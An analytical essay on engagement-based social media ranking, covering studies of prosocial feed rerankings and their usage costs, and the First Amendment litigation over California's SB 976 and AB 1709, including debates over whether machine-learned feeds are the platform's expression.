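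In the simulation, setting the gate's threshold to 1 reduced the share of exposure going to low-credibility tweets by 5%, and setting it to 2 reduced it by 8%. Changing the weights was much less effective. Of 2,083 sets of weights, 74% worsened the gap between low-credibility and mainstream tweets, and only 1% had at least half the gate's effect. The weights X published in August 2026 made no significant difference. If the simulation is right, a company could keep adjusting its weights without fixing the problem.

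But the gate does not detect falsehood. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 tweets, and the gate moved the misleading ones down slightly less than the rest. Tweets that had received a corrective note from X's users also relied less on quick reactions than similar tweets without one. Li and Gao conclude that engagement predictions contain little information about whether a claim is true. Adding a small penalty from a text classifier, which gives the ranker information about the content of posts, helped.

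Li and Gao treat a reply as a sign of thought because writing one takes effort. But in their study of personal values, Epstein and colleagues found that replies match people's values less well than likes do, apparently because people reply to posts that annoy them. A gate based on replies could therefore hold back unreliable websites while promoting arguments. Such a gate would be worth testing on real users for both effects.

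In the reranking trials by Piccardi and by Stray and their colleagues, software started with the posts a platform had already selected, then moved, removed or added some based on their content. The trials show that changing the mix of content can change how people feel, but not why the hostile posts were in the feed to begin with, because they didn't test a version in which the platform itself pursued another goal.

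The evidence that engagement ranking causes more divisive content to appear is fairly good, at least for Twitter in 2023. The evidence is weaker for posts from unreliable sources, because a simulation supports the claim but the Facebook experiment suggests the opposite for the feed as a whole. Outside research has hardly tested the claim for posts that break the operator's rules.

### What another goal costs in usage

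People tend to use platforms less when their feeds are chronological. In the 2020 experiments, people who received a chronological feed spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram. In Twitter's internal tests, the engagement-based timeline also increased time spent, and Gauthier and colleagues saw engagement rise when people on X switched to the algorithm. This is unsurprising, because a chronological feed isn't designed to find the posts a person would most like to see. A company can learn little from these results about how much engagement it would lose with a ranking that is still personalised but has a different aim.

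The Prosocial Ranking Challenge gives the best figures on that. The table shows effects on usage in minutes of active time per day. Average active time was about 5.5 minutes on Facebook, 3.0 on X and 1.8 on Reddit. These averages are low partly because the extension worked only on desktop computers.

| Ranking | Polarisation index (standard deviations) | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
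| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |

The ranking that also demoted toxic posts was one of only two, with Add News, that reduced polarisation by a statistically significant amount. It reduced active time by about 7% on Facebook and about 12% on Reddit but raised it by about 16% on X. Diverse Approval had quite a similar aim, but it had no clear effect on active time on Facebook or Reddit and reduced it by about 17% on X. A ranking's aim alone was therefore not enough to predict its effect on active time.

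These separate figures are more useful than the study's published totals for all five rankings. Those totals, −0.37 minutes on Facebook and +0.32 on X, are almost identical to the results for the two bridging rankings alone. A simple average across the five rankings would give about −0.29 and +0.13, which are smaller effects in the same direction.

The gain on X would be surprising if X had already tuned its feed to keep people there as long as possible. Stray and colleagues infer that some platforms can still make improvements for society without losing usage. X may have been pursuing something other than active time, or pursuing active time badly. Either would be evidence that "maximize usage" did not literally describe X's feed in 2024, at least on desktop computers.

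Other estimates of how much engagement is lost are also low, but less reliable. Milli and colleagues report that demoting hostile posts in the ten-day trial on X did not reduce how much people liked and shared. They also describe a workshop at which 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in a ranking can improve retention. In Li and Gao's simulation, the gate raised expected engagement per view by about 17% at a threshold of 1 and left the top tenth of tweets unchanged. However, the simulated users could not get bored and leave, so the simulation cannot show whether real people would use X less.

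By contrast, the browser-extension experiment that hid toxic text altogether reduced time on Facebook by 9%. Most of the Challenge's rankings reduced Facebook usage by a similar amount, even though they mostly reordered or added posts. Facebook may be less able than X to change its feed without losing usage.

The Challenge also changed the feeds on all three platforms at once. People may have moved some of their time from Facebook to X, where the new ranking was also running. A company that changed only its own feed could therefore lose more of its users' time than these figures suggest.

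## Whether a usage-maximising goal conveys a message

In their challenge, the companies must first show that their feeds are expressive, and EPIC's argument about a "non-expressive goal" addresses this step. If they succeed, the state's burden depends on whether the law targets speech for its content. Courts apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, to laws that do, and the milder intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws.

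### Newspapers, parades and cable systems

US courts have often treated people who compile the speech of others as speakers themselves. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print, free of charge, replies from political candidates they had attacked. The Court reasoned that editors decide what goes into a newspaper. In *Hurley* (1995), it held that Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a parade include a group whose message they did not want to convey. The organisers had not written the marchers' banners, but spectators would see each group as part of the whole. The Court added that a compiler does not need a "narrow, succinctly articulable message" to be protected.

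Cable operators also speak when they choose which channels to carry, according to *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994). But property owners and institutions do not always speak through what they host. The Court let California require a shopping centre to admit people collecting signatures, and let Congress require law schools to admit military recruiters, because neither rule affected the host's own expression.

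### What *Moody* decided and what it left open

*Moody* concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent the cases back without striking down either law, because the lower courts had not worked out everything the laws covered, which they must do before declaring a law invalid in general. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion also explained how the First Amendment applied to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. When platforms use their content rules to decide which posts to display and in what order, she wrote, "they are making expressive choices". EPIC calls this explanation dicta, meaning remarks that a court did not need for its decision, but Kagan wrote that it should inform the lower courts when they reconsidered the cases.

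In the fifth footnote to that discussion, Kagan wrote that the Court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", giving people what they appear to want "without any regard to independent content standards". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, also discussed this kind of feed in a separate opinion. She wrote that the First Amendment implications "might be different" if an algorithm automatically shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like, such as posts similar to ones the user engaged with before.

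Taken literally, the footnote describes a feed that has no content standards and responds only to behaviour. Hardly any large platform runs such a feed. The ranker that X published in early 2026 comes close to responding only to behaviour, but X also removes posts for violence and spam after ranking. Much of the later dispute is therefore about whether courts should apply the footnote to a whole feed or to the part of it that a law regulates.

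### The Ninth Circuit's spectrum

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, was the first to challenge SB 976. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, decided on 9 September 2025, Nelson (2025) wrote for a Ninth Circuit panel that personalised feeds fall along a spectrum, and that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial directions. On this view, an algorithm that promotes the platform's own message is likely to be protected speech, while one that responds solely to users' behaviour "probably is not expressive".

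EPIC cites that last remark as agreement that behavioural ranking lacks expression. The remark suggests which way the judges were leaning, but they did not place any company's feed on the spectrum. Nelson made it while explaining that NetChoice could not sue on its members' behalf, because a court would have to examine each member's algorithm. NetChoice had named six platforms but described how only three worked. It also failed to get the feed rules struck down in general, because it had not shown what else they covered. Nelson wondered whether they covered ESPN, chess.com and Airbnb. He called the question whether feeds are speech "novel" and the record "thin".

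Nelson also held that SB 976 as a whole does not regulate speech by its content, though he thought an exception for shopping and review sites made this a close question. He then applied intermediate scrutiny to a rule that makes minors' accounts private by default, and upheld it. He found that a ban on showing minors how many likes a post has received did target content and was probably unconstitutional. The holding on the law as a whole may matter more in the end, because the feed rules could survive intermediate scrutiny, as the private-account rule did, even if the companies persuade the courts that their feeds are expressive.

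The companies dispute that the feed rules are neutral. In November 2025 Meta, TikTok and Google sued separately, calling the law a content-based restriction, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* (2025) reported. Meta sued in its own name because the Ninth Circuit had ruled that its participation was necessary, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). Davila decided these cases the following August.

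### State courts and TikTok

State judges also faced this question in suits against TikTok. In October 2024, fourteen attorneys general sued the company under consumer protection and similar laws, alleging among other things that its feed induces compulsive use. TikTok replied that its recommendations are protected speech. At least ten of the attorneys general have defeated its motions to dismiss, according to Zhao, but only some of the judges relied on the question *Moody* left open.

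| Court | Date of ruling | Reason for rejecting the First Amendment defence |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | May 2025 | Knowing misrepresentations in commerce have no protection |
| New York | May 2025 | The feed shows the user's editorial choices, as the state alleges |
| Illinois | June 2025 | *Moody* excluded this type of claim |
| North Carolina | August 2025 | A reasonable person would see the user's choices in the feed, not TikTok's expression |
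| Kentucky | February 2026 | The claims target the product's design and marketing |
| California | March 2026 | The claims target design features |
| Massachusetts | May 2026 | The claims target conduct and product design |

The New York, Illinois and North Carolina rulings support EPIC's position most directly. All three judges accepted, at least for now, that a feed can reflect what the user wants without expressing what TikTok thinks. But they were ruling on the states' allegations, not on evidence of how the feed works. The rulings on design and misrepresentation could stand even if a higher court decided that every recommendation was speech. Zhao nonetheless expects the *Moody* footnote to be the more durable ground on appeal, provided the claims about TikTok's algorithm prove true.

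### The unfilled blank

In the California case, each company told Davila what message its feed conveys to users. TikTok said it tells users that the content fits TikTok's values and that "we think you will find it informative and/or entertaining". YouTube said it tells users that they will probably find the videos "interesting and enriching". Meta said it tells users that its services reflect their interests and preferences. Davila treated all three messages as versions of "we think you will find this content interesting".

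His main objection, which he took from California's argument at the hearing, is that this sentence has a blank that the companies do not fill in. They decide to show a user "blank" because they expect the user to find it interesting. An editor who puts a bridge collapse on the front page has chosen that story, whereas a company that tells its software to find whatever a user will watch to the end has chosen a method and accepts what it produces, whether that turns out to be football or crochet. Davila calls the result "merely a mirror" of the user's perceived interests.

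Davila gives the example of cat videos. The companies show them because the user has finished similar videos before, tends to watch videos of that length or lives in a certain place, not because anyone in charge thinks that cats are good animals or that these particular cats are fun to watch. Davila adds that if a company started favouring cats as a matter of editorial policy, some users would enjoy the service less, which would defeat the company's purpose.

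Davila contrasts this with moderation, where people at the company write the rules themselves and ban nudity or hate speech whoever is watching. YouTube's ban on promoting voter suppression, for example, rests on a judgment that such content is seriously harmful. He says decisions like these carry a "moral valence" that personalisation lacks.

The companies argued that people build the systems and choose the objective. He answered that human involvement cannot make a message expressive if it was not already, and that the companies had not shown that choosing to maximise engagement was itself expressive.

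They also relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records for marketing. They argued that data about an audience helps a speaker choose what to say. Davila agreed that such data can make an expressive message more compelling, but the drug companies already had a message. According to EPIC, a sales representative used the records to tell a doctor that one drug would work better than another, not that the doctor might find an advertisement interesting.

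Davila describes companies that have no view about what fills a feed. This description fits the models that predict clicks and viewing time well, but it fits some of the choices people make about the ranking score less well. In 2018, Facebook decided to favour contact between friends, which Zuckerberg justified by users' well-being. That decision reflects at least a partial view of what should fill a feed, and even has a moral tone. Such a preference doesn't make the rest of the score expressive, but it is a reason to doubt Davila's description.

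The reasoning is weakest where it relies on moral valence. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, asks why the Constitution should protect a judgment that content is bad but not a judgment that it will interest someone. The objection is fair, because a reviewer who recommends a comedy for being funny makes no moral judgment, yet the recommendation is plainly speech.

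However, Davila could drop the word "moral" without losing much. That would leave a distinction between choosing a post for what it communicates and choosing it for how a user will probably react. EPIC and Zhao both rely on that version, and Calvert's point about morality does not apply to it.

### Is "relevant to you" a message?

The law professor Jack Balkin would reject that version too. In a passage that Zhao quotes, Balkin argues that algorithms maximise engagement "because human beings programmed them to do so", and that they further human goals in producing an expressive product. On this view the blank does not matter, because a company that wants to hold an audience's attention has a purpose, as a tabloid editor does, and uses the software to find material that serves it. Calvert similarly argues that programmers make an editorial choice when they decide to feed users speech they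 believe will interest them.

Davila answers that a goal is not a message, but this does not explain why the goal of pleasing an audience should be irrelevant when the product is made of speech. EPIC goes further, arguing that the companies' logic would also turn ordinary products and sales into speech. A smart thermostat uses its owner's data to choose a temperature, so the manufacturer would be telling the owner that the temperature takes the owner's preferences into account, and a privacy rule for thermostats would face First Amendment scrutiny. A shop assistant who sells a teenager a fruity beer could likewise be telling the teenager, "You will find this beer interesting."

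These comparisons show that having a human purpose is not enough to make a goal convey a message. They leave open whether a feed is like a thermostat, because videos are speech and temperatures and beer are not. The companies could accept a narrower rule, under which "you may find this interesting" counts as a message only when someone is recommending speech.

That answer does not work against Zhao's counterexample, which consists of speech. If relevance alone were a message, a reverse-chronological feed would convey one too, as long as its maker said it was meant to be relevant and many users found it useful. That would be odd if one agrees with Zhao that such a feed is not expressive. But Zhao takes that premise from Justice Samuel Alito's separate opinion in *Moody*, not from the majority's, and someone who regards newest-first ordering as a modest editorial choice can accept the result.

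The same person would have more trouble explaining the footnote. Every feed that gives people "the content they appear to want" is designed to be relevant. If relevance were clearly enough to make a feed expressive, Kagan would have had no question to set aside. This is decent evidence that the majority did not think *Moody* already protected all personalisation, but not that it would have denied protection.

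EPIC also doubts that anyone receives the companies' message from the feed itself. People know that TikTok's main feed is personalised because TikTok labels it "For You", not because a series of videos conveys it. Davila made a related point in an earlier ruling on SB 976, in 2024, that a user who concludes that the platform thinks they like cooking is interpreting the feed rather than reading something the platform has said. This argument seems weaker than the others, because newspaper readers also have to infer why the editors put a story on the front page, and the choice is still the editors' expression.

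### Cable operators also gave customers what they wanted

Stuart Benjamin, a law professor, sees *Turner* as a precedent that favours the companies. Cable operators chose channels at least partly according to what they thought customers wanted, and the Supreme Court still treated their choices as speech. If a cable company speaks when it adds a sports channel because subscribers like sports, TikTok might also be speaking when it shows someone a football video because that person likes football.

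EPIC replies that the Court protected cable operators because they sought to communicate on a wide variety of topics and in many formats, and each channel contributed to that variety. It sees TikTok as more like a hypothetical cable operator that tracked each household's viewing and changed the channel in whatever pattern earned the most money, without knowing or caring what was on.

Zhao has two other answers. First, a person who picks a channel for its popularity inevitably knows something about it, so some judgment of its subject and quality will affect the choice, whereas TikTok's software allegedly never receives that information. Second, the cable operators' preferences were human preferences, whatever the reason for them. The operators may have chosen a channel to please viewers, but that was not the message their choice conveyed. At TikTok, Zhao argues, the entire instruction is "show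 relevant videos."

The answer about missing information depends on whether TikTok's software uses captions, sounds and hashtags, which is disputed. The answer about human preferences depends instead on how far a company can hand its choices to software and still call them its own, which Barrett and Alito also questioned in *Moody*.

*Turner* also weakens another of EPIC's arguments. EPIC says behavioural feeds are often a "hodge-podge" without a common theme, like people who happen to be walking together with random signs. A cable package also lacks a common theme. In *Hurley*, the Court described cable programming as "individual, unrelated segments" and contrasted it with a parade, a year after it had recognised cable operators as speakers. The lack of a theme therefore cannot by itself disqualify a feed. EPIC can still point to a difference in how the items got there, because someone at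 the cable company knew what each channel was.

### Almost every feed has content standards

Two other law professors, Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier, argue that the class of algorithms in the *Moody* footnote is "probably close to nil", because all platforms moderate. Meta similarly argued to Davila that the footnote could not apply to Facebook's feed, because the feed is full of moderation decisions. Calvert adds that, according to Kagan, the judgments in a platform's content rules "show up in Facebook's and YouTube's main feeds". Calvert thinks those feeds inextricably blend value judgments with giving people what they want.

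This is persuasive as a reading of the footnote. Kagan wrote about whole feeds, not their components, and about a lack of "any regard" for content standards. If Meta has removed hate speech from a feed, the feed reflects some regard for those standards.

Davila thought Meta was reading too much into the passage. He wrote that *Moody* considered only content moderation, and that one moderation decision does not make everything else in the feed expressive. Otherwise a company could protect any data practice by adding a ban on nudity. EPIC compares this to architecture, where the choice between Beaux-Arts and Brutalism may be expressive but most building decisions are functional, so a court asks which aspect of building a rule affects. On this approach, even if part of the feed is expressive, a court must still ask whether SB 976 interferes with that part.

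That argument does not depend on the footnote. The laws in *Moody* would have made platforms carry or promote posts they objected to, much as Florida had made the *Miami Herald* print a candidate's reply. SB 976 does not require a company to show any particular post, and the company can still remove whatever it finds objectionable. Even if Douek and Lakier are right that no real feed fits the footnote, California can argue that SB 976 does not restrict what *Moody* protected.

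How well this works depends on whether a company can remove the behavioural data without disturbing its moderation, which is easier when moderation removes posts than when it demotes them. EPIC also acknowledges that courts apply intermediate scrutiny when a rule about the functional part of something incidentally affects the expressive part. If Meta proved such an effect, California would have to justify the feed rules.

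### The users' right to receive speech

The First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information and ideas. TikTok and YouTube argued that SB 976 violates this right by making posts harder for minors to find. Their argument resembles the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection that the law burdens teenagers whether or not the platforms are speaking.

The companies relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not punish a man for having obscene films at home. Davila distinguished the case partly because the central question before him was whether the companies' curation is expressive. That distinction does little to address a teenager's interest in seeing videos. A video about chess is its maker's speech, and the teenager has the same interest in seeing it, whether or not YouTube expresses anything by recommending it.

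Davila's better answer is that SB 976 removes no posts and minors can still search for them. The Ninth Circuit had already noted in 2025 that minors could search for other users' content or follow its creators. In *United States v. Playboy* (2000), by contrast, most cable operators had responded to a federal rule on sexually explicit channels by not showing them for two-thirds of the day, so none of their subscribers could watch them during those hours.

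The companies reply that search is a poor substitute on services of this size. YouTube hosts 20 billion videos, and a search helps only someone who knows what to look for. Calvert stresses that minors have substantial First Amendment rights and that California is denying them an efficient way to receive lawful speech. In the first case, MediaPost reported, NetChoice argued that looking at single posts is a mistake because each is part of a "larger offering".

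California's side can point out that the law allows other ways of discovering videos. EPIC suggests that YouTube could create channels on college basketball, crochet or cats and let minors add them to their feeds, or rank videos by quality or popularity. Parents can also consent to the usual feed. These options reduce the burden on users but probably do not eliminate it, since a teenager with an unusual interest would get less from a list of popular videos than from a feed tailored to that interest.

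Davila rejected the claim because search was still available. A court that saw the loss of personalised recommendations as a real burden on access would have to decide whether protecting minors' mental health justified that burden. Davila did not reach that question, so the claim based on users' rights could succeed on appeal even if the companies fail to show that they are speaking.

### The appeal and the suits over AB 1709

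Davila's order is preliminary. He decided only that the companies had not shown they were likely to win their challenge to the provisions, and wrote that further facts could reveal that they are unconstitutional. California may enforce the provisions in the meantime. The Ninth Circuit reviews such an order for abuse of discretion, which includes legal mistakes. Its judges can therefore reject Davila's view of what makes a feed expressive without finding that he misunderstood how the feeds work.

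The companies asked Davila to suspend the feed rules during the appeal. He refused on 21 August because they had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). On 10 September all three pressed the Ninth Circuit to block enforcement, as MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reported. California defended the law in a filing on 6 October, calling personalised feeds "habit-forming, addictive" and harmful to children, according to MediaPost. That argument concerns why the state may regulate feeds, and it would matter most if the court decided that feeds are speech.

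From 1 January 2027, a company will have to apply the law's feed restrictions to every user it has not reasonably determined to be an adult, not only to users it knows are minors.

A second California law, AB 1709, is due to take effect the same month. It would bar social media companies from offering "addictive" features, including recommendations, infinite scroll and autoplay, to anyone under 16. Meta, Google and TikTok filed separate suits against it on 4 November. *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026) reports that they want the courts to block the law before it takes effect. Meta argues that the law would make the state the "editor, curator, and controller of online speech". EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* dismisses most of the challenge as a repeat of the case before Davila.

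A Ninth Circuit ruling on whether personalised ranking conveys a message would settle only part of the dispute over AB 1709. Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship* reports that the companies also claim Section 230, which shields platforms from liability, bars the law. Infinite scroll and autoplay raise a separate question, because they affect how posts follow one another, not which posts the software selects.

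## Whether delegation and disowned results make the feed less the operator's speech

Even if a court accepted that choosing posts because they will interest somebody can be expressive, the companies would still have to show that they made the choice. EPIC gives two reasons to doubt that they did. First, a company that lets software write the selection rules may no longer be exercising the judgment that the First Amendment protects. Second, if the software promotes posts that the company condemns, the feed is poor evidence of what the company thinks.

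EPIC writes that people who train such software give up the ability to "control, explain, understand, or predict" its output. But a company can lose some of these abilities and keep others. X's staff can't predict which 35 posts a user will get, or fully explain the list afterwards, but they can still control what kinds of posts tend to appear. Facebook's experiment with vaccine posts, for example, reduced debunked content without anyone picking individual posts.

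### The questions Barrett and Alito asked

The delegation argument draws on two separate opinions in *Moody*. *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes both at length. Justice Barrett began with an easy case in which people at a company decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them. She thought the First Amendment protected that decision even if the algorithm did most of the deleting with no person involved.

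In Barrett's harder case, a platform's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it only to remove whatever is "hateful". She left open whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice if a large language model decides what is hateful. She wrote that technology "may attenuate the connection" between removing posts and people's right to decide for themselves which ideas deserve expression.

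Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, contrasted platforms with the newspapers of 1974, whose copy editors marked up typescript with a blue pencil. He wrote that algorithms now do most of the platforms' curation and content moderation, using factors that the platforms "may not even know". He asked whether decisions that even the researchers who build the algorithms don't really understand are as expressive as human ones, and suggested that the Court should at least consider the question.

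EPIC counts these four justices as believing that machine learning may make even content moderation less expressive. The count is right, but the justices were mostly asking questions. Barrett's doubts matter most because, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) points out, she was one of only five justices who joined the majority opinion in full.

Barrett's two cases differ in how much the instruction leaves to the software, which is little for "posts promoting this candidate" and nearly everything for "hateful." A company can leave less to the software by writing a detailed definition and having staff label thousands of examples. A classifier trained on those examples still learns its own rule, but the labels contain the company's judgments. Those judgments are much harder to find if the company instead rents another firm's language model and gives it a one-word instruction.

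An instruction to maximise usage leaves the software at least as much to decide as an instruction to moderate "hateful" content does, and it doesn't name a kind of message. A court could therefore protect the moderation tool without protecting an engagement ranker. If it refused to protect the tool, the ranker would have little chance of protection, which is why EPIC says the case for behavioural ranking is "even weaker" than the case for automated moderation.

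### Barthold's objection

In *Barrett's Moody Concurrence*, a podcast episode from the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) calls the concurrence "oddly popular, wholly wrong" and defends First Amendment protection for algorithms and AI. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper from the same month, argues that companies exercise protected editorial control earlier in the process, when they select training data, set objectives and shape guardrails.

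The paper is about AI output in general, but its argument also applies to feeds. The training data would be the logged behaviour the company chose to use, the objective would be its ranking weights, and the guardrails would be its filters and demotions. Vanderbilt Law School's *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms* describes a similar argument by scholars who hold that all algorithms embed human choices and values "at every stage". They conclude that the First Amendment covers the algorithms, but that courts need a new standard for deciding how far governments may regulate them.

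This is a good answer to the claim that nobody chose anything, but as with EPIC's smart thermostat, a human choice need not convey a message. Littlejohn, in *The First Amendment as Suicide Pact*, warns that if algorithms are speech, Tesla's lawyers could resist regulation of self-driving cars as a restraint on their software's speech. Barthold's side can reply that a feed arranges speech and a car does not, but that reply depends on what the software handles, not on how many choices its makers made.

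Davila suggested that the companies may have stressed their employees' role to address Barrett's concern about technology. But his ruling does not depend on delegation, because he held that human involvement cannot give a feed a message it otherwise lacks. His reasoning would still apply if Meta's staff had ranked every post by hand using only each user's viewing history.

### Speech certainty

The most precise version of the delegation argument comes from Austin and Levy (2025), in *Speech Certainty*, an article in the *Stanford Law Review* that EPIC cites repeatedly. Their principle is that words or images count as a person's speech only if that person knows what they are saying when they say it. They test it on three invented social networks:

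- MeatUp is for people who hate vegetables. Its programmer writes code that rejects any post containing the word "eggplant".
- PlumsUp is meant to show only photos of plums. Its programmer works out that an image that is at least 70% purple has a 78% chance of being a plum, and writes code that publishes every such image.
- PlumGPT has the same aim, but a trained model decides whether a photo shows a plum. It is right 88% of the time.

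Austin and Levy would protect MeatUp and PlumsUp but not PlumGPT. By their figures, about 220 of every 1,000 photos published on PlumsUp would not show plums, compared with about 120 on PlumGPT, so they would deny protection to the more accurate site. For them, protection depends on who wrote the rule. When a lilac appears on PlumsUp, the programmer knows why, because the code did exactly what she programmed it to do. PlumGPT's programmer did not write the model's rule and cannot fully explain it.

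Unlike PlumsUp's programmer, PlumGPT's programmer did not write the rule and cannot fully explain it. "Certainty" seems the wrong name for this difference, because PlumsUp's programmer does not know what any photo shows either. Austin and Levy say she would keep her protection even if her code had an unexpected bug, since the machine would still be executing that code, but a trained model also executes its stored numbers.

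The test would also be hard to apply. Suppose training had produced a single number, a cut-off of 70% purple. The programmer could explain that completely, so by Austin and Levy's reasoning the output would presumably be her speech, just as it is on PlumsUp. She might still be able to explain a model with ten numbers, but not one with a billion. Because Austin and Levy treat full explanation as a yes-or-no matter, a court would have to decide at what point a model became too complicated for its output to count as the programmer's speech.

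A more serious difficulty is that companies also use learned rules to enforce their content policies. Austin and Levy accept this and say that automated removal loses protection along with ranking and recommendation. Only removals that people carry out after the model has classified the post would clearly stay protected. Under their view, a state could forbid a platform from using a trained classifier to remove pro-Nazi posts, although EPIC gives the exclusion of such posts as an example of protected expression.

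The *Moody* majority treated enforcing content rules as expressive, so requiring speech certainty would remove much of the protection that decision appeared to give. Austin and Levy call the consequences "jarring" but reply that the Court was working from an undeveloped record. EPIC uses their article more cautiously, to argue that machine learning further weakens a claim that was already weak. A court probably could not take the article's argument further than that without undoing *Moody*, because if learned moderation can be speech, a feed can be speech even when a machine learned the rule behind it.

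Austin and Levy also think that users have no more right to receive such output than to hear wind in the trees. That may be true of the order in which videos appear, but each video is somebody's speech. Barthold likewise relies on Americans' right to encounter ideas whatever their source. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, users' rights are probably a more important reason to protect AI output than the rights of the program's creators.

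### Is software different from a human editor?

In *Machine Manipulation*, a note in the *University of Colorado Law Review*, Peters argues more moderately that an AI editor deserves less protection than a human one. A platform still has autonomy in the sense of a claim to be left alone by the government, but it exercises much less autonomy in the everyday sense, because nobody there deliberates about most of the posts it shows. Peters quotes a Florida judge's finding that "well north of 99%" of what gets onto a social media site is never reviewed. A Texas judge called the question of whether a human or an AI decides "a distraction".

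According to Peters, some people at Google resisted using machine learning in its search engine because engineers could fix a bad result in the old system by adding a rule. The effects of a change to a learned system are hard to isolate, a problem that researchers call "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Google adopted machine learning anyway because it thought the benefits outweighed the loss of control.

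Peters concedes that a publisher keeps its protection when it hands decisions to other people. A newspaper's owner, for example, can appoint an editor, go on holiday and read the paper only when it comes out. But Peters argues that human delegates come with assumptions and guarantees, such as those in a contract, that nobody can count on with AI. EPIC makes the related point that librarians inevitably learn something about the books they recommend, if only from the titles.

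This argument has some merit. An editor told only to sell more copies would still know not to fill the front page with photographs of people being killed. An engagement ranker has no such limit unless someone builds one in, and Instagram's failure in February 2025 showed that graphic violence can reach users when a safeguard fails. In other respects, though, companies have more control over software than over employees. A company can run two versions of a model side by side, which a newspaper owner cannot do with an editor. It can try the new version on a small group of users, measure what it shows them and withdraw it if the results are unwelcome.

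Peters's other argument is that AI manipulates users. A ranker rewarded for engagement learns from each person's behaviour how to influence them in ways they cannot see, and may even change what people want so that they become easier to please. If this is right, it strengthens the case for regulation, but it does not show that the selection isn't the company's, since a person can manipulate an audience and still be speaking.

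### The parade committee

EPIC combines delegation and disavowal in an analogy based on *Hurley*, the Boston parade case. In the analogy, the parade committee lets a random, unvetted third party choose the marchers and asks only for eye-catching banners. The third party puts a float that defames Irish people at the front. EPIC says the committee could hardly then claim the selection as its own pro-Irish expression.

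The analogy is persuasive about that claim but less persuasive about the companies. They vet their software by testing new versions and by filtering posts before and after ranking. They also claim a different message. An insulting float contradicts "we are proud to be Irish" but is consistent with "you will find this eye-catching", which is close to the message they told Davila their feeds convey. TikTok is partly an exception because it said that its feed also conveys to users that the content is "consistent with our values". A recommended video that breaks TikTok's rules contradicts that message.

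Even after its mistake, the committee would also keep the right to reverse the choice it had delegated. If it tried to remove the float and the state ordered it to let the float march, the order would interfere with the committee's expression just as the Massachusetts rule did in *Hurley*. The same right helps platforms when a law forces them to carry posts, as the Texas law did, but it doesn't help much against SB 976, which leaves them free to remove whatever they like.

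In *Hurley*, the Supreme Court noted that the parade organisers had been rather lenient about whom they admitted, and held that a speaker does not lose protection by combining many voices or by failing to edit them down to one exact message. Loose control is therefore compatible with expression. EPIC needs to show that engagement ranking involves even looser control, and the instruction the software receives is better evidence of that than the presence of content the platform disowns.

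### Does disavowal add anything?

Davila also touches on disavowal when he writes that the companies' rules express the judgment that content encouraging self-harm is bad, but that their recommender systems "may nonetheless promote this same content". He says this while explaining why SB 976 does not raise the problems in *Hurley* and the newspaper case. The point supports his view that moderation and personalisation follow different standards, but his conclusion that the feeds carry no message does not depend on it.

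A company's disavowal of what its feed shows matters little once a court has decided whether the feed's goal is expressive. If maximising usage is not an expressive goal, the feed is not the company's speech, even if it shows only harmless kitten videos. If the goal is expressive, a banned video that the user watches to the end still serves it. The company has then either sent conflicting messages through its policy and its feed or made a mistake.

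Speakers do not normally lose protection because they make mistakes. Newspapers print corrections, and a columnist may infuriate the editor who hired them. A newspaper is also still speech when its editors choose stories to sell copies. Even Austin and Levy do not treat disavowal as important in itself. The lilacs on PlumsUp break the site's plums-only rule, but they count as part of the programmer's speech because her speech is the collection she published, not the aims in her guidelines.

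Disavowal can still be useful evidence when a company claims that its whole feed expresses its content policy, as Meta does by pointing to the number of moderation decisions in its feed. Suppose that moderators remove 98 of every 100 videos that break a rule. If the ranker shows the other two about as often as similar lawful videos, the company has an imperfect filter. If it shows them ten times as often, the ranking undermines the policy, and the company can hardly say that the ranking expresses it. One notorious video, or even a month of them, is not enough to tell these cases apart. That requires comparing how often the ranker shows prohibited posts and similar lawful ones, which hardly any outside study has done.

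A company's response to discovering the problem may be more informative. Facebook fixed the fault that had disabled demotions, which suggests imperfect control. Zuckerberg refused to cut "downstream MSI" further if that would materially reduce interaction, which looks more like a decision. His refusal helps the case for holding Facebook responsible for what its feed showed, but not EPIC's argument about lack of control.

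### Speaker or host

Responsibility matters because Section 230 generally keeps a website from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a platform claims the feed as its own speech to defeat a regulation, someone suing over a recommended video may use that claim against the platform.

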